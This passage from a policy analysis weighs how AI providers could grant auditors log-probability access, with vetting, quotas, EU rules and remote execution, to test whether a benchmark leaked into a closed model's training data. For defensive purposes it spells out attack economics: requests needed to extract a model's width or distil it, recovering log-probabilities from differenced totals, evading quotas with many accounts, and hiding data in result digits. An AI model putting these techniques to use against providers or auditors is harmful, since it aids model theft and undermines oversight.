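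Researchers also cannot use an open-weight proxy to tell whether a benchmark leaked into a closed model's training data. Nor can they use it to detect whether a service changed overnight, because the downloaded proxy stays the same whatever the provider does. They cannot use it to measure how often a closed model gives a rare harmful reply, either. If an open model gives such a reply once in ten million attempts, a closed model with different safety training could do so a thousand times more or less often.

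Models with known training data are still the best for checking whether a test works, as Oren and colleagues did for contamination and Duan and colleagues did for membership scores. To apply such a test to a closed model, an auditor still needs that model's log-probabilities.

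## Proposals for graded access

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a provider trained its newest model on a public benchmark of 1,000 questions. The contamination test by Oren and colleagues, run on 50 blocks of questions in 52 orders each, requires the model to score 2,600 texts of about 2,000 tokens each and costs about $10 in total. The team can't run the test because the provider's API doesn't return log-probabilities for supplied text.

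The provider could let the team run this test without giving everyone the same access. It could approve particular people, allow access to only some of its models, or limit the number of requests. It could also keep the log-probabilities on its own computers and release only the result of the test.

### Vetted researchers

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they need. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models to which the researchers had internal access. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of access often determines whether they can carry out a project.

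Bucknall and Trager recommend that providers build a research API, a separate service for outside researchers. It would return logits, let users choose how the software picks tokens, allow fine-tuning and keep old model versions available. They found logits particularly important for research on robustness, which tests how models perform on unusual or hostile inputs. They also want the API to let researchers calculate perplexity, so it should return the prompt log-probabilities that the university's test needs.

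Under their proposal, the provider would give the most sensitive access only to researchers it has reason to trust, perhaps after they sign a confidentiality agreement. A board independent of the provider's research would weigh the benefits and risks of each project, and each project would get only the access it needs. The university's test needs one log-probability for each supplied token. The team could do without logits, lists of alternatives and logit bias, and withholding them would make its access far less useful for recovering the model's last layer.

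An approved user could still misuse those log-probabilities, for example by having the model score a student model's replies. The provider would have to rely on contracts, records of every request and accounts that expire. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, also recommends time-bound access. A confidentiality agreement could also be a problem for this audit because the team wants to publish its result, and Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that such agreements could limit what researchers can publish.

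Current programmes mostly offer something other than log-probabilities. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that gave academics access to AI models or computing power in September 2026, including programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six gave credits, two gave seats in a shared workspace, one gave computing time and one gave a mixture. Credits pay for more queries but don't change what each query returns, so they wouldn't help a team that can already pay for its queries but needs log-probabilities.

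One of the ten, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, comes closer to what the team needs. It gives specialised access to eligible life sciences organisations, so the company already has a process for checking who a user is before granting such access. Anthropic could presumably use a similar process for log-probabilities.

Researchers without approval can still run text-only tests from an ordinary account, but the provider might mistake their repeated requests for an attack and close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, if the researchers follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. It also asks them to promise not to close the accounts of people doing such research. The paper adds that companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide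 what counts as good faith, as they were under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time.

The two promises would protect someone who tries thousands of times to make a model reproduce a benchmark question. But neither would make an API return log-probabilities, so the university team still could not run its own test.

### Auditors and regulators

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need much more than generated text. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they can easily miss rare failures. Text-only access also prevents them from testing a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

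Prompt log-probabilities would help with rare failures and with filters, but Casper and colleagues mainly ask for access to the model's weights and internal states, and for information about how the developer built it. They class token probabilities as grey-box access, a middle level between text-only and full access. In comparing auditing techniques, they give only one example of what probabilities add, a type of attack that uses them to search for inputs that make the model fail.

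That information includes the training data, which could answer the university's question more directly than log-probabilities could. An auditor could search the data for the benchmark's questions and immediately find any exact copies, even if the developer had shuffled them, but might miss translations and paraphrases. Giving an auditor this access would also expose far more of the developer's work than 5.2 million log-probabilities would, so a developer would probably resist it more strongly.

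*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives those risks more weight. It argues that text-only access is the minimum for an informative audit and avoids some of the dangers of deeper access, but it does not specify when an auditor needs more. The university's contamination test is a case where text-only access is not enough.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest gives them the model's outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. The middle level adds log-probabilities, logits and fine-tuning, and the highest gives full access to the model's internals. They support sharing log-probabilities because evaluators can measure a model's abilities and tendencies more precisely with them than by sampling. They also warn that evaluators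 could use log-probabilities to work out the model's width.

These levels are meant to clarify the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Following the Code is one way for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must have independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's relevant appendices and lists logits, activations, gradients and chains of thought as examples of adequate access.

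However, an example is weaker than a requirement. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means. Companies may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match best practice to their lowest level of access, which doesn't include log-probabilities, and the state of the art to their middle level, which does. If this is right, a company could give an evaluator only text and still argue that it had followed the Code.

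The university team would also have to be one of the company's evaluators and show that its audit concerns a serious risk. It could reasonably argue this for a benchmark that measures a dangerous ability, but a benchmark of school mathematics would be much harder to bring under the Code. Under the Code, companies can show the validity of their evaluations by, among other things, keeping test data out of training. A company can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on certain benchmarks. If the old model had trained on the questions, its inflated score could make a more capable successor look equally safe.

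Regulators have a stronger right of access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover logits and log-probabilities, though it doesn't mention them. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission must give reasons and a deadline with each request, and a provider that refuses faces fines. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

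The university can't use Article 92 itself. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model to check compliance when it lacks enough information, or to investigate risks across the EU. The Commission could appoint members of the team as independent experts to work on its behalf. The provider would then no longer choose the auditor, but the AI Office is unlikely to use this power for every suspicious benchmark score.

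### Open-weight and less capable models

Providers could grade access by model, without checking who the user is. Chauvin asks for log-probabilities from open-weight models and from closed models that are not, or are no longer, among the most capable, where he sees no threat of theft. A host that runs open-weight models in vLLM would only have to let customers use settings that vLLM already has.

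Log-probability access would restore cheap monitoring for changes on the services where Chauvin and colleagues found most of the changes they suspected. It would also help developers who use these services to classify text or estimate confidence. For open-weight models, the main remaining risk is that log-probabilities could help a user reconstruct a service's hidden prompt.

Exposing the log-probabilities of closed models outside the frontier carries more risk than Chauvin suggests. Copiers could train student models on these log-probabilities, and if a provider trained its cheap model on the outputs of its best one, a copy of the cheap model would also gain some of the best model's abilities. But copiers could already make a better model by training on the best model's text, so the additional loss to the provider is probably small.

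Under this scheme, the university team could test last year's model but not the newest one, which is the one it asked about. Developers often reuse training data, so evidence that last year's model was trained on the benchmark would raise suspicion about its successor, but the developer may have since removed the benchmark. If the provider opened each model after releasing a better one, the team would eventually get its answer. By then, customers would have spent months choosing between models based on a score that might be inflated. The team would also need the old model to stay online, which is one reason Bucknall and Trager ask for stable versions.

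### A limit on requests

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes the research question of how levels of access between text-only and full access affect the risk of model theft. For log-probabilities, the answer depends partly on how many requests each use takes.

A provider could return one log-probability for each token of a supplied text, with no alternatives and no logit bias. To measure a model width of 4,096 in the usual way, an attacker would need the log-probabilities of slightly more than 4,096 different tokens after each of slightly more than 4,096 openings. One request contains only one token after any given opening, so the attacker would have to send about 17 million requests. Distillation on 10 billion tokens, as in Samsung's smaller experiment, would take 5 million requests of 2,000 tokens each.

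| Use | Requests | Months at 5,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| The university's contamination test | 2,600 | Less than 1 |
| Distillation on 10 billion tokens | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Measuring a width of 4,096 | About 17,000,000 | About 3,400 |

A limit of 5,000 requests a month would therefore let the university finish its test in one month, while either attack would take a single account more than 80 years. The provider should limit requests rather than tokens, because the contamination test uses few requests but long texts, while an attacker measuring the model's width can use very short ones. If each account could use 10 million tokens a month, an attacker sending prompts of one or two tokens could finish in less than six months.

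The limit would also allow other research. Explaining an answer with ContextCite takes 32 requests, so a user could explain about 150 answers a month. But a business that sorts 10,000 messages a day would exceed the limit on the first morning. A developer had the same problem with Google's former daily quota after only three calls.

Quotas fail when one person can open many accounts. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report could have sent 120 million requests a month under this limit, enough for both attacks in the table. A provider relying on a quota would also have to check identities, at least for prompt log-probabilities.

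### Running the test where the model is

Instead of sending log-probabilities to the university, the provider could have the calculation done on its own computers. The university needs surprisingly few numbers to learn whether the model saw the benchmark:

| What leaves the provider's computers | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| The log-probability of every token | 5,200,000 |
| The total for each version of each block | 2,600 |
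| The average difference for each block | 50 |
| The p-value | 1 |

A user who can choose any text can work out individual log-probabilities from totals alone. If a text has a total of -41.3 and the same text without its last token has a total of -38.7, the last token's log-probability is -2.6. A copier could recover any log-probability this way with two requests. The provider can prevent this by approving the complete list of texts before it scores any of them. The university's 2,600 texts contain the same questions in different orders, so no text is another with one token removed.

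Casper and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement, proposed by the organisation OpenMined. The provider gives auditors full access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors use these to write and debug their test, then submit the program for the provider to run on the real model. The university team could develop its test this way without seeing any log-probabilities from the real model. The provider would still have to inspect the program, because its author could hide other information in the digits of the results. Fifty numbers with 16 digits each can hold about 2,700 bits. Two digits each would be enough for the test and would reduce this to about 330 bits.

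Auditors who need to explore the model freely could instead work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site auditors could use prompt log-probabilities for any of the tests in the earlier sections, and the company could stop them from removing files. Auditors could still remember a simple number such as the model's width, or use what they learned in a later job. Casper and colleagues reply that employees already pose the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

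On-site access makes sense for a long investigation of a model's internals, but travel alone would cost the university far more than its $10 test. Submitting a program would suit the university better. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make such a service flexible and comprehensive enough for rigorous audits while keeping the model secure. A contamination test is one of the easier cases, since its inputs and output are known in advance.

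The main weakness of these arrangements is that the provider, which benefits from a favorable result, could run the program on a different model or change the answer. The sealed hardware that Cai and colleagues tested would guard against this, but the university would still need evidence that customers get the same weights.

Sometimes an auditor can hide the right answer from the provider. A news site that had put a random number in an article could submit that number among 999 others without saying which one was real. The provider would return 1,000 losses, and only the site would know which to look at. This works less well for a public benchmark, because the provider can look up the published order. The university could at least give the provider less time to prepare by keeping its choice of benchmark secret until it submitted the program.

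### Who gets approved

All the schemes that depend on vetting raise the question of who gets access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports special access for academics but warns that it could entrench inequalities between institutions. Lavinda found that five of the ten programmes accept only certain types of institution. Researchers who win an award may also face delays at their own institutions. Lavinda's university required its IT department to review even free AI tools, and 18 days after she asked to use a 25-seat workspace she had been awarded, she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single, self-reported case, but a large university with an established approval process could presumably have started work sooner.

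Vetting by subject also has a drawback. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that if a company picks experts in the fields it considers most urgent, it may miss contributions nobody expected. For example, a company looking for experts on biological weapons might never have approved the inventors of the contamination test.

A provider could reduce both problems by judging the request instead of the applicant's employer. The university's request consists of a fixed list of texts and a published statistical test, so it would carry almost the same risk if an independent researcher submitted it. Lavinda also suggests that programmes measure how many recipients use their awards and how long they take to start.

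A harder objection is that providers would choose who scrutinises them. A company could approve friendly researchers and reject a team that had embarrassed it before, without explaining why. The independent board that Bucknall and Trager propose would help only if the company couldn't replace its members after an unwelcome decision. They also suggest an outside organisation to act as an intermediary between developers and researchers, but warn that it could raise barriers to entering AI research or concentrate power in the leading companies.

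The Code's definition of an independent evaluator would rule out anyone who depends on the company financially or whose conclusions the company controls, but the company could still choose among the evaluators who qualify. Only the Commission's power to appoint experts removes that choice. Developers also need a way to object, because an auditor might ask for data that would let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle such disputes.

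Security teams worry more about fake and resold accounts. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the reported distillation campaigns broke their terms of service. Those terms did not prevent the campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum warns that someone who copies a model can reproduce its abilities without its safety measures, so the harm could extend beyond the provider's profits.

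Vetting limits this danger because it involves few accounts. If a provider approved 200 projects as large as the university's, and every one secretly passed its log-probabilities to a copier, the copier would receive about 1 billion values. That is a tenth of the number of tokens in Samsung's smaller experiment, and all the values would be for texts the provider had approved. Ordinary accounts would be a much easier source of training data. The provider could also enforce its contract with a university, which it can hardly do with thousands of accounts under false names.

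Vetting does not help most developers, however. A three-person company that sorts support messages has no research proposal to submit, yet it may need log-probabilities for every message. It needs them only for generated text, and about five alternatives at each position would usually be enough. A provider could offer these log-probabilities to every customer and reserve prompt log-probabilities for approved projects. This would give copiers somewhat better training data. A small developer who wants to trace an answer to the documents it was based on needs prompt log-probabilities, and would have to use a quota or switch to an open-weight model.
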